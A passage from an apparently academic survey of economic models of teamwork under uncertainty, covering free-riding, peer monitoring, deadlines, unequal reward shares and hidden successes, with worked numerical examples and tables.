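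The threat of slower work in future is more useful. Suppose the two researchers agree to work at full effort until their belief is close to 0.2. If either sees the other idling, both switch to the slow equilibrium with visible effort. The threat is credible because neither gains by working at a different pace after the switch. At even odds, idling for 0.1 units of time saves at most 0.02 in effort, while the switch lowers the shirker's expected payoff by about 0.10. A researcher who idled from the start would gain only if it went unnoticed for at least about 0.6 units of time, which is most of the 0.69 units the two need to finish the planned work.

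The researchers still cannot get each other to keep working at beliefs below 0.2. At the lowest belief at which anyone works, failure ends the project and everyone benefits from success, so members cannot punish a shirker by withholding future cooperation. Each member then works only if p is at least c, as someone working alone would. Hörner and colleagues describe the same pattern in a model by Besanko and Wu in which firms' research also affects each other's profits. If the overall effect on other firms is positive, firms in the best equilibrium research at full intensity until their belief falls to the threshold of the symmetric Markov equilibrium.

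The table shows each member's expected payoff in the running example, starting from even odds. The figures for punishment are upper limits that a team can approach if its members notice shirking almost immediately.

| | Team of two | Team of five |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.155 | 0.155 |
| Visible effort, no punishment | 0.161 | 0.161 |
| Hidden effort | 0.241 | 0.279 |
| Visible effort, with punishment | 0.262 | 0.329 |
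| Team optimum | 0.282 | 0.391 |

Monitoring can leave a team better or worse off than hidden effort would, depending on how its members use what they see. A larger team stands to gain or lose more.

### The conditions for monitoring to help

Monitoring harms a good-news team when the project is doubtful, members can do each other's work, and they respond to visible shirking only by becoming more optimistic. This might describe colleagues who are unwilling to confront one another. When they see that little has been done, they conclude that the project still has a chance and do some of the missing work themselves. The harm is small if they are nearly certain that the project is feasible. It is also small at first if they are impatient enough to work at full pace with or without monitoring. In the example with two researchers, that would take a discount rate above about 1.2 at even odds of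 feasibility. When breakdowns are the only news, monitoring has the opposite effect because visible shirking makes teammates more pessimistic.

Monitoring helps only if members notice shirking quickly and are willing to slow down in response, even though this hurts them too. That willingness is hard to sustain because, after someone has shirked, the project looks more promising than it would have otherwise, and everyone would do better if they forgave the shirker and returned to full effort. If members expect forgiveness, the threat of a slowdown won't deter shirking. Hörner and colleagues show which outcomes such threats can support, but a team that can see everyone's effort may still end up in the slow equilibrium.

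Even successful punishment speeds up the work without raising the chance of success, which remains 0.375 in the example. Members will continue at beliefs below 0.2 only if somebody changes what they earn.

An employer can reward team members for monitoring each other. Park and Song (2025), in *Non-Monitoring Monitoring in Teams*, studied an employer who offers wages, plus bonuses for reporting free-riders, and pays both only if the team succeeds. If the bonuses are large, a member who expects others to shirk prefers to work and monitor them. This deters everyone from shirking, so in equilibrium nobody has to monitor anyone.

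## What a deadline does to the project game

Bonatti and Hörner found that a team that works too slowly can sometimes do better by committing to give up early, even though a deadline can only take opportunities away. Here, a deadline means that nobody benefits from a success after a fixed time T. Effort remains hidden, but members can no longer count on a teammate to finish the job eventually.

### Working backwards from the last moment

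Just before the deadline, nobody can gain by waiting, because there is no time left for a teammate to succeed. A unit of work is worth p to the member who does it and costs c, so everyone works at full effort if p is above c.

Earlier on, each member has to consider what she would get without the extra work. Suppose that everyone will work at full effort from now until the deadline, and let W be the payoff each member can then expect if the project is feasible. A member who skips a piece of work now cannot make it up later, because she will already be working as hard as she can. If she does the work, it succeeds with probability p per unit, and she gets 1 instead of W. So she works as long as

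p(1 − W) ≥ c.

If the project is feasible, n members working at full effort succeed at rate n, and each bears a cost of c per unit of time. With τ units of time left,

W = [(n − c)/(n + r)] × [1 − e^(−(n + r)τ)].

W is zero at the deadline and larger the more time is left, since a teammate is then more likely to succeed.

In the running example (two researchers, r = 0.1, c = 0.2 and even odds at the start), the condition at the start is 0.5(1 − W) ≥ 0.2, so W can be at most 0.6. By the formula, W is within this limit if the deadline is at most 0.573 units of time. Both researchers then work at full effort from the start until they succeed or run out of time. Their belief falls as they work, which weakens the incentive to continue, but W falls quickly enough to offset this.

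If the deadline is longer, full effort throughout is not an equilibrium. Suppose the researchers set the deadline at 0.69, just long enough for their belief to reach 0.2 at full effort. W would be 0.66 at the start, and a unit of work would be worth only 0.17 to the person doing it. This is less than its cost, so each would rather let the other begin.

The researchers therefore start slowly, at the same declining pace as in the game without a deadline, and switch to full effort once the remaining time is short enough. With a deadline of 2, the slow phase lasts 1.76 units of time, during which each researcher's pace falls from 0.30 to 0.17 and the belief falls to 0.30. Both then work at full effort for the last 0.24 units and give up at a belief of 0.21.

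Külpmann notes that Bonatti and Hörner's equilibrium has no last-minute rush, because the rush in Külpmann's model comes from rising marginal costs. This is true of the project game without a deadline. With a long deadline, however, effort jumps near the end because members have run out of time to rely on each other. The best plan in the project game has everyone working at full effort from the beginning, so a late jump, unlike in Külpmann's model, is a sign that members were holding back earlier.

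### What the team gains and what it gives up

The table shows what different deadlines do in the running example, when each researcher's maximum pace is 1.

| Deadline | Time at the slow pace | Time at full effort | Belief on giving up | Chance of success | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.354 | 0.226 | 0.1708 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.316 | 0.2298 |
| 0.573 | 0 | 0.573 | 0.241 | 0.341 | 0.2443 |
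| 1 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.228 | 0.352 | 0.2428 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.24 | 0.212 | 0.366 | 0.2415 |
| None | all | 0 | approaches 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.2412 |

With a deadline of 0.573, the researchers give up at a belief of 0.241, when another unit of work would still be worth the effort to each of them. The chance of success drops from 0.375 to 0.341, but success, if it comes, takes 0.23 units of time on average instead of 1.25. Without a deadline, the two would need about 3 units of time to do as much work.

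These effects nearly cancel out for the researchers themselves. Working at full effort until their belief falls to 0.2 would raise each one's payoff by 0.020, but stopping at 0.241 instead lowers it by 0.017. The deadline therefore leaves each researcher only 0.003 better off, which closes less than a tenth of the gap between the equilibrium without a deadline and the team optimum of 0.282.

The gain is so small because a deadline does not change what members can expect from a feasible project. When a researcher is just willing to do the first piece of work, W must be 0.6, whether the deadline is 0.573, longer, or there is none. If the project is feasible, the benefit of finding the solution sooner exactly offsets the risk of running out of time.

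The deadline helps only when the project is infeasible and all work on it is wasted. Each researcher would eventually put 0.69 units of effort into an infeasible project without a deadline, but puts in 0.57 with a deadline of 0.573. Discounting narrows the difference because the deadline makes the wasted effort come sooner, but the present cost of that effort still falls from 0.118 to 0.111. The project is equally likely to be feasible or infeasible, so each researcher's payoff is 0.5 × 0.6 minus half of this cost.

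A deadline would not help if everyone knew the project was feasible. Each researcher's payoff would be 0.8 without a deadline and the same with the longest deadline that keeps both at full effort. In this model, delay therefore justifies a deadline only when there is also some doubt about whether the project can succeed.

A larger team has more to gain from working efficiently, but a deadline achieves less of that gain. No deadline can raise a member's payoff above p₀ − c, which is 0.3 in the example, because W cannot exceed 0.6 while members are willing to work from the start. In a team of five, the longest deadline that keeps everyone at full effort is 0.199. It raises each member's payoff from 0.2785 to only 0.2803, while the team optimum is 0.391.

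### How fast people can work

The gain is slightly larger if people can work faster. Suppose that the maximum pace rises without limit, so that the team can carry out any amount of work almost at once. Discounting then no longer matters during the final spell, and the condition for both researchers to do a total of X units of work in one burst is

0.5 × [1 − (1 − 0.2/2)(1 − e^(−X))] ≥ 0.2.

The largest burst that satisfies this is X = ln 3, or 1.10 units. It cuts the odds from 1 to 1/3, so the researchers give up at a belief of 0.25. Their chance of success is 1/3, and each gets 0.2451. Without a deadline, nobody works faster than 0.3, so the maximum pace makes no difference and each still gets 0.2412.

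Very patient people who can work only at an ordinary pace are in much the same position, because the payoff depends on how much work they can do before discounting takes effect. If the discount rate is 0.01 instead of 0.1, the payoff without a deadline remains 0.2412, while the longest deadline that keeps both at full effort gives 0.2450. The timing differs much more, since without a deadline the more patient pair would take ten times as long to succeed.

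### Whether this is the best deadline

In the running example, the longest deadline that keeps everyone at full effort is also the best one. A shorter deadline cuts off work that the team would do at full effort and that is worth more to the two researchers together than the effort it takes. A longer one adds a slow spell at the start. Calculations for slow spells of every length show that the payoff falls steadily towards 0.2412 as the deadline is extended. The same calculation leads to the same conclusion for a team of five, and for two researchers with no limit on their pace. These numerical results do not prove that the conclusion holds in general.

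Setting the deadline too early hurts the researchers much more than setting it too late. Any deadline longer than 0.573 is still slightly better than none, but one below about 0.556, only 3% too short, leaves them worse off than having none. At 0.5, each researcher loses 0.011 compared with no deadline, more than three times what each would gain from the best deadline. A team that is unsure of its own numbers should therefore lean toward a longer deadline.

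Georgiadis (2017), in *Deadlines and infrequent monitoring in the dynamic provision of public goods*, says that Bonatti and Hörner showed that a well-chosen deadline can achieve the team optimum. No deadline can do so here, because the optimum requires the researchers to continue until their belief falls to 0.1, and nobody who receives a reward of 1 will work at beliefs below 0.2.

### When the deadline arrives

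When the deadline arrives, the researchers would gain by working past it. Their belief, 0.241, still exceeds the cost of effort, 0.2, so even someone working alone would continue. Each could expect a further payoff of 0.025 if they both continued at the slow equilibrium pace, or 0.060 if they worked as the team optimum requires.

Economists call an agreement renegotiation-proof if the people bound by it would never all prefer to replace it. Georgiadis points out that deadlines are not renegotiation-proof. Everyone on the team would agree to an extension, so nobody would go to court to enforce the original date. The team would want to extend any new deadline too.

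If the researchers expect an extension, the deadline does not affect their work beforehand. They start at a pace of 0.3, as they would without a deadline, and each gets 0.2412. A deadline that might hold has a weaker effect than one that certainly will. Suppose the project ends at the deadline with probability π and otherwise continues at the slow pace. The net benefit of a last-minute unit of work is then π(p − c) instead of p − c. If members think an extension is as likely as not, their incentive to finish on time is half as strong, and the final spell of full effort is shorter.

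A promise to stop working is also hard to check. Since effort is hidden, each researcher could secretly continue alone after the project officially ended, and at a belief of 0.241 she would gain from doing so. A deadline therefore has to end the reward or access to something the work requires. A prize competition with a closing date ends the reward. A grant or laboratory lease that runs out takes away the means of working, as does a drilling lease that expires if the holder has not drilled.

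Such an obstacle does not have to make further work impossible. If restarting the project costs each researcher more than 0.025, for example because they have to find a new laboratory, they will not restart it just to keep working slowly. A cost of more than 0.060 each would deter even a team that expected to cooperate perfectly afterwards.

Members could also ask a third party, such as a funder, to enforce the deadline. But a funder that benefits from a discovery will be as tempted as the researchers to allow more time. One that does not benefit could still accept a payment for an extension, and the two researchers together would be willing to pay up to 0.05. A funder that runs many projects has a better reason to refuse, because other teams would hear about the extension and expect one too.

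An employer may want to end a project early to reduce what it pays workers. In Moroni's model, workers on a long project can hold back now and still earn a bonus later, so the manager must pay them extra to work now. She reduces this extra pay, called procrastination rents, by ending the project earlier than is efficient, which removes some of the later chances to earn a bonus. Because she and the workers could still gain jointly by continuing past the deadline, she must be able to commit to it.

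### A date that enforces itself

Georgiadis suggests how a team could do without outside enforcement, using a model in which the project is known to be feasible. The members know exactly how much work it needs, each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, and they receive their reward once they see that the work is complete.

If members can see progress continuously, they work too little overall but do too much of the work early, because people work harder as the goal comes closer, so a member who gets ahead encourages the others. In the project game with visible effort, by contrast, fruitless work discourages teammates. Suppose two members have a discount rate of 0.1, a reward of 1 each and one unit of work to do, and working at pace a reduces a member's payoff by a²/2 per unit of time. Georgiadis's solution implies that the efficient completion time is 1.2 units, but that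 the members take 2.1 with continuous monitoring and no deadline. A shorter deadline makes them work harder, but they still do too much of the work early.

Team members do better if nobody checks progress until the efficient completion date. Working harder early on then doesn't change what the others do, so each member spreads the work out efficiently. To ensure they finish on time, the team commits to checking progress on that date and then not again until much later. If the work is incomplete at the first check, everyone must wait until the second for the reward. When the gap is long enough, each member prefers to finish by the first date, and the team reaches the optimum without threatening to abandon the project.

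This solution is hard to apply to the project game. If members know how much work the project needs and it is incomplete on the planned date, they can be sure that someone fell short. But when the project may be impossible, a team can do all the work it planned and still fail. A success also becomes public as soon as it happens, so the team cannot withhold the reward until a later check.

### Unequal pay instead of a deadline

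Weinschenk (2016), in *Procrastination in teams and contract design*, argues that a deadline adds no benefit if team members can revise their effort frequently and write the best possible contract for dividing the reward. In that model too, members may procrastinate because they hope to benefit from what others do later. The remedy is a discriminatory contract, which treats members differently even if they are equally able.

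An earlier version, *Procrastination in Teams, Contract Design and Discrimination* (Weinschenk, 2011), shows that members with equal shares begin to work only shortly before the time limit. Similarly, members in the project game do almost nothing until the final spell if they are very patient and the deadline is far off.

In the running example, unequal shares can replace a deadline. Success is worth 1 to each researcher, or 2 in total. Suppose this is money they can divide as they like, and they give it all to one of them. The other then has no reason to work. The one with the whole prize has nobody to wait for, so she works at full effort until her belief falls to 0.1, the point at which the team should stop. The chance of success is 0.444, the same as at the team optimum, although one person takes twice as long as two. The pair's expected payoff is 0.548, compared with 0.489 under equal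 shares with the best deadline and 0.564 at the team optimum.

If the researcher who receives the prize pays her colleague 0.274 at the start, both are better off than with the best deadline. Adding a deadline to this contract could only make things worse, because it would cut short work worth doing. The team also needs to know only whether the project has succeeded, not who was responsible.

A less extreme division can also work, but the person with the larger share may not come out ahead. If one researcher gets 1.2 and the other 0.8, there is an equilibrium in which the first does all the work. Her expected payoff is 0.228, while her idle colleague's is 0.302. Weinschenk likewise found that team members with higher wages can be worse off than those with lower wages.

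Even members who accept unequal treatment may not have the money for these contracts, or may not want to take the risk. In the example, the researcher who buys out her colleague pays 0.274 for certain, even though the project will probably fail. Weinschenk examined how the problem changes when limited liability restricts how much a member can lose, and when members might sabotage the work. Unequal shares also suit the project game especially well because its effort costs are linear, so one person can do the work of two without a higher cost per unit. In the one-off team described at the beginning, where costs were not linear, giving everything to one member made the team worse off.

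Wu shows that unequal rewards are not always necessary. If the team can see how hard each member was working at the moment of the breakthrough, it can base rewards on that alone, without knowing who made the discovery or what anyone did earlier. In equilibrium, everyone is working equally hard at that moment and receives the same reward. But a team cannot use this scheme if effort is completely hidden.

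A deadline requires neither that record nor a reward that members can divide. Two researchers who each get full credit for a joint discovery may be unable to transfer that credit, but they can still enter a competition with a closing date.

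## Deadlines when success can be hidden or the work needed is unknown

In the project game, the best deadline adds only 0.003 to each researcher's payoff. A deadline can help far more when team members can hide their successes. Campbell, Ederer and Spinnewijn (2014), in *Delay and Deadlines*, studied two such partners, such as entrepreneurs each trying to raise money for a joint venture. Neither can see how hard the other is trying or whether the other has found an investor.

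### Two partners who can keep a success secret

The partners know that the venture is feasible. Each chooses an effort between 0 and 1, at a cost of c per unit, and finds an investor at a rate equal to that effort. The first success makes the venture worth A to each partner. A success by the other partner adds a smaller amount, B. Either can launch the venture at any time, and until one does, each loses d per unit of time. At the deadline, they launch with whatever they have.

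Suppose B < c < A. A first success is then worth the effort to the partner who makes it, but a second is not, so a partner who succeeds stops working. If she tells the other, he stops too, and they launch at once. For example, let A = 1, B = 0.25, c = 0.5 and d = 0.05.

When the deadline is far away, the partners hold back much as the two researchers do. A partner who puts off a unit of work loses d per unit of time, but saves c if the other succeeds in the meantime. The loss equals the expected saving when the other works at a pace of d/c, which is 0.1 in the example. A partner who succeeds during this phase reveals it immediately. If she kept quiet, the other would continue at 0.1, and she would gain 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025 per unit of time from the chance of a second success but lose 0.05 from the delay.

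Close to the deadline, a partner who has not succeeded works at full effort. A partner who has succeeded then gains up to 0.25 per unit of time by staying silent and still loses only 0.05, so they hide their success and let the other keep working.

This cannot go on for long, because each partner knows that the other may be hiding a success. Let φ be the probability that the other has not yet succeeded. When both work at full effort and reveal nothing, φ falls from 1 to e^(−t) after t units of time. A partner's own success adds A if the other has nothing and only B if the other has already succeeded. Working is therefore worthwhile only if, at the deadline,

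φA + (1 − φ)B ≥ c.

In the example, φ must be at least 1/3. The longest deadline that keeps both partners at full effort throughout is

X = ln[(A − B)/(c − B)] = ln 3 = 1.10.

Even at the end of this period, silence still pays, since 1/3 × 0.25 = 0.083 is more than 0.05.

If the deadline is somewhat longer than X, the partners do the same total amount of work but spread it out or start later. With a deadline of 3.33, for example, in one equilibrium both are idle for the first 2.23 units of time and then work at full effort for the last 1.10. Campbell and colleagues see this as a version of Parkinson's law, the saying that work expands to fill the time available.

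Silence can last for at most

Y = (1 − φ*)B/d = 3.33,

where φ* is the limit of 1/3. A partner who succeeds at the start of the silent phase has a 2/3 chance of gaining 0.25 if she waits for the deadline, which is just enough to make up for 3.33 units of delay. If the deadline is later than that, the partners begin with the slow phase, in which they reveal any success at once, and become silent when 3.33 units of time remain.

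### Why secrecy makes the partners work harder

If successes are public, a partner who puts off work may never have to do it, because she will hear if the other partner succeeds first. Waiting would not spare her any work if he kept his success secret. His success would still make her own less valuable, whether she works now or later.

A success is also worth more to the partner who achieves it, because she can rest while the other continues to work. With a deadline of 1.10, a partner who succeeds at the very beginning expects a payoff of 1.11, compared with the 1 she would get by launching at once. Campbell and colleagues proved that these advantages outweigh the discouragement of thinking the other may have already succeeded. In the example, partners work at full effort for the last 1.10 units of time before a deadline if successes are private, but for only the last 0.59 if they are public.

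The table shows the expected payoff of each partner in the example, net of the costs of effort and delay.

| Deadline | Private successes | Public successes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.449 | 0.458 |
| 1.10 | 0.612 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.500 |
| 3.33 or later, or none | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Working alone, each would get 0.45. At the team optimum, both work at full effort and launch after the first success, and each gets 0.725. If successes are private, a deadline of 1.10 therefore closes about half the gap between the slow equilibrium and the optimum. If successes are public, no deadline helps, just as none helps in the project game when everyone knows the project is feasible.

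The gain comes from speed. Without a deadline, the partners take 5 units of time on average to succeed, and each loses 0.25 to delay and 0.25 to effort. With a deadline of 1.10, the venture is still worth 1 on average, and each partner loses more to effort (0.33) but only 0.05 to delay.

One finite deadline is best because each partner's payoff rises until X and then falls. Before X, extra time lets the partners do more work that is worth the effort. Between X and Y, more time only adds delay. Misjudging the deadline matters less here than in the project game, where a deadline that is 3% too short is worse than none. Here, any deadline between about 0.62 and 3.33 is better than none. If the deadline is very short, the partners would work at full effort even if successes were public, so secrecy may only make them wait after one has succeeded. This is why public successes give a slightly higher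 payoff in the first row of the table.

As in the project game, the partners may be tempted to extend the deadline. In the example, there is a 1 in 9 chance that neither has succeeded by then.

### Rewards, go-betweens and larger groups

Campbell and colleagues point out that using a bonus for each success to motivate the partners can backfire, because a partner who expects the other to work harder has more reason to hide a success. They suggest a reward that shrinks over time, which encourages both effort and disclosure.

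Another option is a go-between who does none of the work but hears reports of success in confidence. If she launches the venture only after both partners have succeeded, one partner can report success without causing the other to stop. This avoids the waste when both have succeeded and each is waiting for the other.

However, the go-between must not care too much about the team's welfare. In the example, a second success is worth 0.25 to each partner, or 0.5 in total, which only equals the cost of the effort, even before counting the loss from delay. A go-between who wanted the best for the team would therefore launch after the first report, and partners who knew this would not report their successes. One who considers only what the venture is worth to her and what she loses from delay may be willing to wait, so she gets more honest reports.

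A larger group cannot sustain full effort for as long, because someone is more likely to have already succeeded. In the example, adding a third partner reduces the longest deadline that keeps everyone at full effort from 1.10 to 0.48, assuming a third success would add nothing.

### When nobody knows how much work is needed

In the project game, past work affects the chance of success only through doubts about feasibility. But when a legal team searches a room for a document that must be there, each box without it makes the next box more likely to contain it. Külpmann's model allows for both cases. The project needs an unknown total amount of work, each member receives 1 when the team has done enough, and working at pace a costs ca² per unit of time.

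The hazard rate, h, is the chance of success per unit of further work, given that the work so far has not been enough. It rises in the document search and falls in a project that may be impossible.

To see how members choose their pace, suppose one of them puts off a small piece of work for a moment. At pace a, an extra unit of work costs her 2ca. For each unit she postpones, waiting has four effects per unit of time:

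- She pays for the work later, which saves her 2ca × r, where r is the discount rate.
- Her team of n may succeed before she does it, which saves her 2ca × hna.
- If this piece would have completed the project, her reward comes later, which costs her rh on average.
- In that case she also has to keep working in the meantime, which costs her h × ca² on average.

If the savings are larger than the losses, she moves work to later, which raises her later pace and makes that work more costly. She stops moving it when her pace rises just fast enough to cancel the remaining gain. This gives Külpmann's equation for the symmetric equilibrium:

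rate of increase in a = (n − ½)ha² + ra − rh/(2c).

At the deadline, members can no longer gain by waiting, so each works until the cost of another unit of effort, 2ca, equals its chance of success, h. The final pace is therefore h/(2c). At that pace, the last two terms of the equation cancel and the first is positive, so effort must be rising just before the deadline, even if the hazard rate is falling. Külpmann calls this the last-minute rush.

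The rush is easiest to calculate for two members who do not discount the future, with c = 1 and a constant hazard rate of 1. With τ units of time left, each works at a pace of 1/(2 + 1.5τ). The pace is 0.125 when 4 units remain, 0.2 when 2 remain, and 0.5 at the deadline. At the team optimum, the pace is 1/(1 + τ), which is 0.2, 0.33 and 1 at the same times. Free-riding lowers the pace throughout but does not cause it to rise. Both paces start low because success is less urgent when the team still has time to achieve it at a gentler pace.

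### When past work encourages or discourages

The final pace depends on how much work the team has already done, because h depends on it. Külpmann calls this the past-effort effect. The table shows each member's pace at the deadline for three projects that start with a hazard rate of 0.5, again with c = 1. The first is a search through an archive for a document that is equally likely to be anywhere in it, and searching the whole archive takes 2 units of work. In the second, past attempts don't change the next attempt's chance of success, as in rolling dice. The third is the report's usual project with even odds of being feasible.

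| Work already done | Archive search | Dice | Possibly impossible project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.09 |

Each empty box encourages the people searching the archive, while each failed attempt discourages those working on the possibly impossible project. If there is no deadline and members discount the future, their pace follows the hazard rate, so they speed up throughout the archive search and slow down throughout the possibly impossible project.

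The effect occurs even when members cannot see each other's effort, because they know the plan and can work out how much the team should have done by now. If one member secretly does extra work in the archive, the others do not speed up, but the boxes they open next are more likely to contain the document.

Bonatti and Hörner's 2011 model is the discouraging case, because the project's hazard rate equals the belief p, which falls with every failed attempt. Effort doesn't rise gradually as the deadline nears, because each unit of effort lowers a member's payoff by the same amount at any pace.

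Discouragement and procrastination are separate, although Külpmann equates the negative effect of past effort with what Bonatti and Hörner call procrastination. In the project game, members procrastinate even when past work cannot discourage them because they know the project is feasible.

Discouragement can also make a team's pace misleading. Külpmann shows that by any given date, a team in equilibrium has done no more total work than it would have at the team optimum. But when the hazard rate falls, the members may be working faster at that date than the optimum requires, because a team following the optimum would already have done more work and so would have less hope of success.

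A manager may be able to change the hazard rate by redefining success. Külpmann suggests, for example, that a project could count as successful once the team has explored every reasonable approach, even if none of them works. Each failed attempt would then bring the team closer to its goal, as it does for the searchers in the archive.

### Checking progress partway through

In the projects Georgiadis studied, members know how much work is required, and a single check on the efficient completion date can lead them to the team optimum. Adding an earlier check makes the outcome worse.

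In the earlier example, two members have one unit of work to do, a discount rate of 0.1 and a reward of 1 each. Suppose they must finish by a deadline at time 1.2, which is close to the efficient date. If nobody checks progress before then, each works at a nearly steady pace and expects a payoff of 0.789. If they also check progress at time 0.6, each starts at a pace of only 0.26. They double their pace immediately after the check, and the expected payoff falls to 0.778.

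A member who skips some work before the halfway check avoids all the effort it would have taken. Once the check reveals the shortfall, both members have to make it up, so she ends up doing only half of what she skipped. In a team of n she would do 1/n of it, and Georgiadis found that each member's effort jumps by a factor of n after every such check. Continuous monitoring instead leads members to do too much of the work early.

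Georgiadis acknowledges that monitoring isn't useful in this model, because members can always work out how far the project should have progressed. If progress depended partly on luck, members would also learn from a halfway check how much work was left.

### Feedback that rewards hidden effort

Fruitless work in the project game can only discourage teammates, but in *Uncertainty-driven cooperation* (Cetemen, Hwang and Kaya, 2020), hidden effort can encourage them because it improves the feedback the team receives. A team works for a fixed period on a project of unknown quality, and members share the output at the end. Each unit of effort produces more when the project is better. During the project, everyone sees the same noisy feedback, such as early sales figures, which improves with both the project's quality and the team's effort.

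Members can't see each other's effort, so one who works harder than expected makes the project look better than it is. Her teammates become more optimistic and work harder too. Suppose their initial information about quality is as precise as the feedback from one unit of time, and each unit of effort raises the feedback by one unit. If she puts in 0.2 units more than they expect during that time, their estimate of quality rises by 0.1. Her own estimate doesn't change, because she knows the improvement came from her extra effort.

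Everyone has this incentive and knows that the others do too. In equilibrium, they allow for the extra effort when they read the feedback, so nobody is misled. They still have to make that effort, because otherwise disappointing results would discourage their teammates. This incentive to encourage teammates offsets some of the free-riding. It would disappear if everyone knew the project's quality, because feedback could not change anyone's mind about it.

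Cetemen and colleagues also identified what they call the ratchet effect, which limits this. When a member makes her teammates more optimistic, they expect her to work harder as well. She doesn't share their optimism, so she does less than they expect. The next feedback then disappoints them, and their optimism fades.

A manager can make the optimism last by withholding feedback, for example during the final phase of the project. Cetemen and colleagues found that, under some conditions, a team produces the most if it receives feedback only once. They also found that a manager who can measure each member's output may still do better by rewarding the team as a whole. Joint rewards lead to free-riding, but they also give members a reason to encourage each other.

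### News of success that arrives late

A success can also stay hidden because news of it arrives late. In Gordon, Marlats and Ménager's model of such delays, partners alternate between full effort and none.

Suppose a project is certainly feasible, news of a success takes half a unit of time to arrive, and a partner has been working at full effort for at least that long. If no news has arrived, there is a 39% chance that the partner has succeeded in the last half-unit. Someone who pauses for half a unit will find out whether the partner has succeeded, and may avoid some useless work. Once both have paused and heard nothing, they know that neither has succeeded, and it makes sense to start again.

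### Which results of the 2011 model survive

In all these models, team members are tempted to rely on others, but they don't always work too little. In the example with the two entrepreneurs, the team would do best to stop after one success. With the best deadline, they achieve 1.33 successes on average, because each keeps working without knowing what the other has found. Cetemen and colleagues also found that members who find effort especially burdensome may work more than is efficient, to encourage teammates who can respond more easily.

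Whether larger teams are slower depends on how costs rise with effort. If each unit of effort costs the same at any pace, a member stops working once teammates do more than a certain amount. This applies to the entrepreneurs when the deadline is far away, so their total pace would fall from 0.2 to 0.15 if a third joined them. If each unit costs more at a faster pace, as in Külpmann's model, the first bit of work costs little, and members cut back by less than the others add. With c = 1, r = 0.1, a constant hazard rate of 1 and no deadline, one person works at a pace of 0.23. Two people work at a total pace of 0.30 and five at 0.47, so larger teams finish sooner even though each member does less.

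In the project game, nobody works once their belief that the project is feasible falls below 0.2, so a feasible project may never succeed. In Külpmann's model, each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last, and working very slowly is almost no burden, so members continue however pessimistic they become. Without a deadline, a feasible project will therefore eventually succeed, though it may take a very long time.

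The steady decline in effort is even less robust. It occurs only if the hazard rate falls, members discount the future, any deadline is far away, and news of success arrives promptly.

Whether and why a deadline helps depends on the model. In the 2011 model, a deadline reduces the work that the team wastes on an impossible project. The entrepreneurs know that their project is possible, so a deadline helps them for a different reason: it makes it worthwhile for a partner who succeeds to hide the success, which keeps the other working. In Külpmann's model with a constant hazard rate, neither reason applies, and members always do better with more time. Two patient members expect a payoff of 0.75 each if they have 4 units of time, and 0.86 if they have 8.

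Bonatti and Hörner find that more monitoring can hurt a team, and several of these models give similar results. The entrepreneurs do better when they cannot see each other's successes, unless their deadline is very short. Georgiadis's teams put off work when there is a halfway check, and frequent feedback shortens the period of optimism that Cetemen and colleagues describe. But people who don't know that a teammate has succeeded may work on a problem that is already solved, so what a team should reveal depends on how its members will respond.

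## When the public news is failure: how beliefs come apart

In the project game, teammates agree about the project's prospects even though they cannot see each other's effort. In Bonatti and Hörner's 2017 model, such agreement is impossible for a wide range of starting beliefs. The participants begin with the same belief, see the same public news and reason correctly, but in the example below, one can end up putting the probability of danger at 3% and another at 32%.

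### A cheaper process that may be dangerous

Each player can use a safe technology or a risky one, which is cheaper if it turns out to be harmless. Players cannot see which technology the others are using, but everyone sees a breakdown, which can happen only if the risky technology is dangerous. After the first breakdown, all players return to the safe technology for good. Bonatti and Hörner's examples include new drugs, medical devices and hydraulic fracturing. They also mention tax evasion by people who do not know how good the authorities are at detecting it, since evading is private but getting caught is usually public.

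Suppose there are two firms. The safe process costs each of them 1 per unit of time. The new process costs nothing if it is harmless. If it is dangerous, a firm that uses it has one breakdown per unit of time on average, and each breakdown costs that firm 5. The discount rate is r = 0.1, and both firms initially believe that the new process is dangerous with probability q = 0.5. A breakdown at one firm does not harm the other, so each firm cares about the other's choices only because it can learn from them.

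The ratio γ compares the extra cost of using a dangerous process with the cost of the safe one. Here it is (5 − 1)/1 = 4. (In the paper, p stands for the probability of danger and u for the share of resources a player keeps in the safe technology, so a higher u means less risk.)

### How confident a firm has to be

Suppose a firm plans to adopt the new process and considers starting a moment earlier. If the process is harmless, this saves 1 per unit of time. If it is dangerous, the firm loses 4, since it pays 5 on average instead of 1.

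But an early breakdown is also a useful warning. Without it, the firm would go on losing 4 per unit of time until the next breakdown at either firm. Let D be the average length of that wait, after discounting. A dangerous process breaks down at a rate of 1, so the chance of a warning reduces the loss from 4 to 4(1 − D). Starting is worthwhile if

1 − q ≥ 4q(1 − D), or q/(1 − q) ≤ 1/[4(1 − D)].

If the other firm will never start, D is 1/1.1 = 0.91, and the odds of danger have to be below 2.75, which is a belief of 0.73. If the other firm is already using the process, a warning will probably arrive soon anyway, so there is less reason to risk producing one. D falls to 1/2.1 = 0.48, and the odds have to be below 0.477, which is a belief of 0.32. With n firms, the threshold odds are (1 + r)/(γr) if no other firm will ever start and (n + r)/[γ(n − 1 + r)] if all the others are already using the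 process.

A warning saves both firms from further losses, so as a team they do best if both start at any belief below 0.84. If they act separately, they never start when their belief is above 0.73, so they learn nothing. When it is below 0.32, both start at once. The difficulties arise when the belief is between 0.32 and 0.73.

### Why the firms cannot settle on fixed dates

Suppose firm B starts at once. Firm A does best to wait 0.74 units of time, until silence has lowered its belief from 0.5 to 0.32. But if A is going to start at 0.74, B prefers to wait until 1.48, which is 0.74 after A, because waiting reduces its expected cost per unit of time from 0.643 to 0.608. A then prefers to wait until 2.22, and B in turn prefers 2.96.

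A firm that expects the other to start later than about 2.69 does best to start at once. The wait has now passed that point, so A goes back to starting immediately and the cycle begins again. Bonatti and Hörner proved that, between the two thresholds, no set of fixed plans is an equilibrium, whatever the number of players.

In the project game, members resolve a similar conflict by working at a moderate pace. The two firms might do the same by running the new process in only some of their plants. But a firm that secretly takes a little more risk than planned, and has no breakdown, becomes more confident and wants to take still more. A firm that secretly takes less risk has less evidence of safety than the other firm supposes, so it worries more and becomes even less willing to start. Hörner and Skrzypacz contrast this with the secret shirker in the project game, whose optimism leads him back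 to work.

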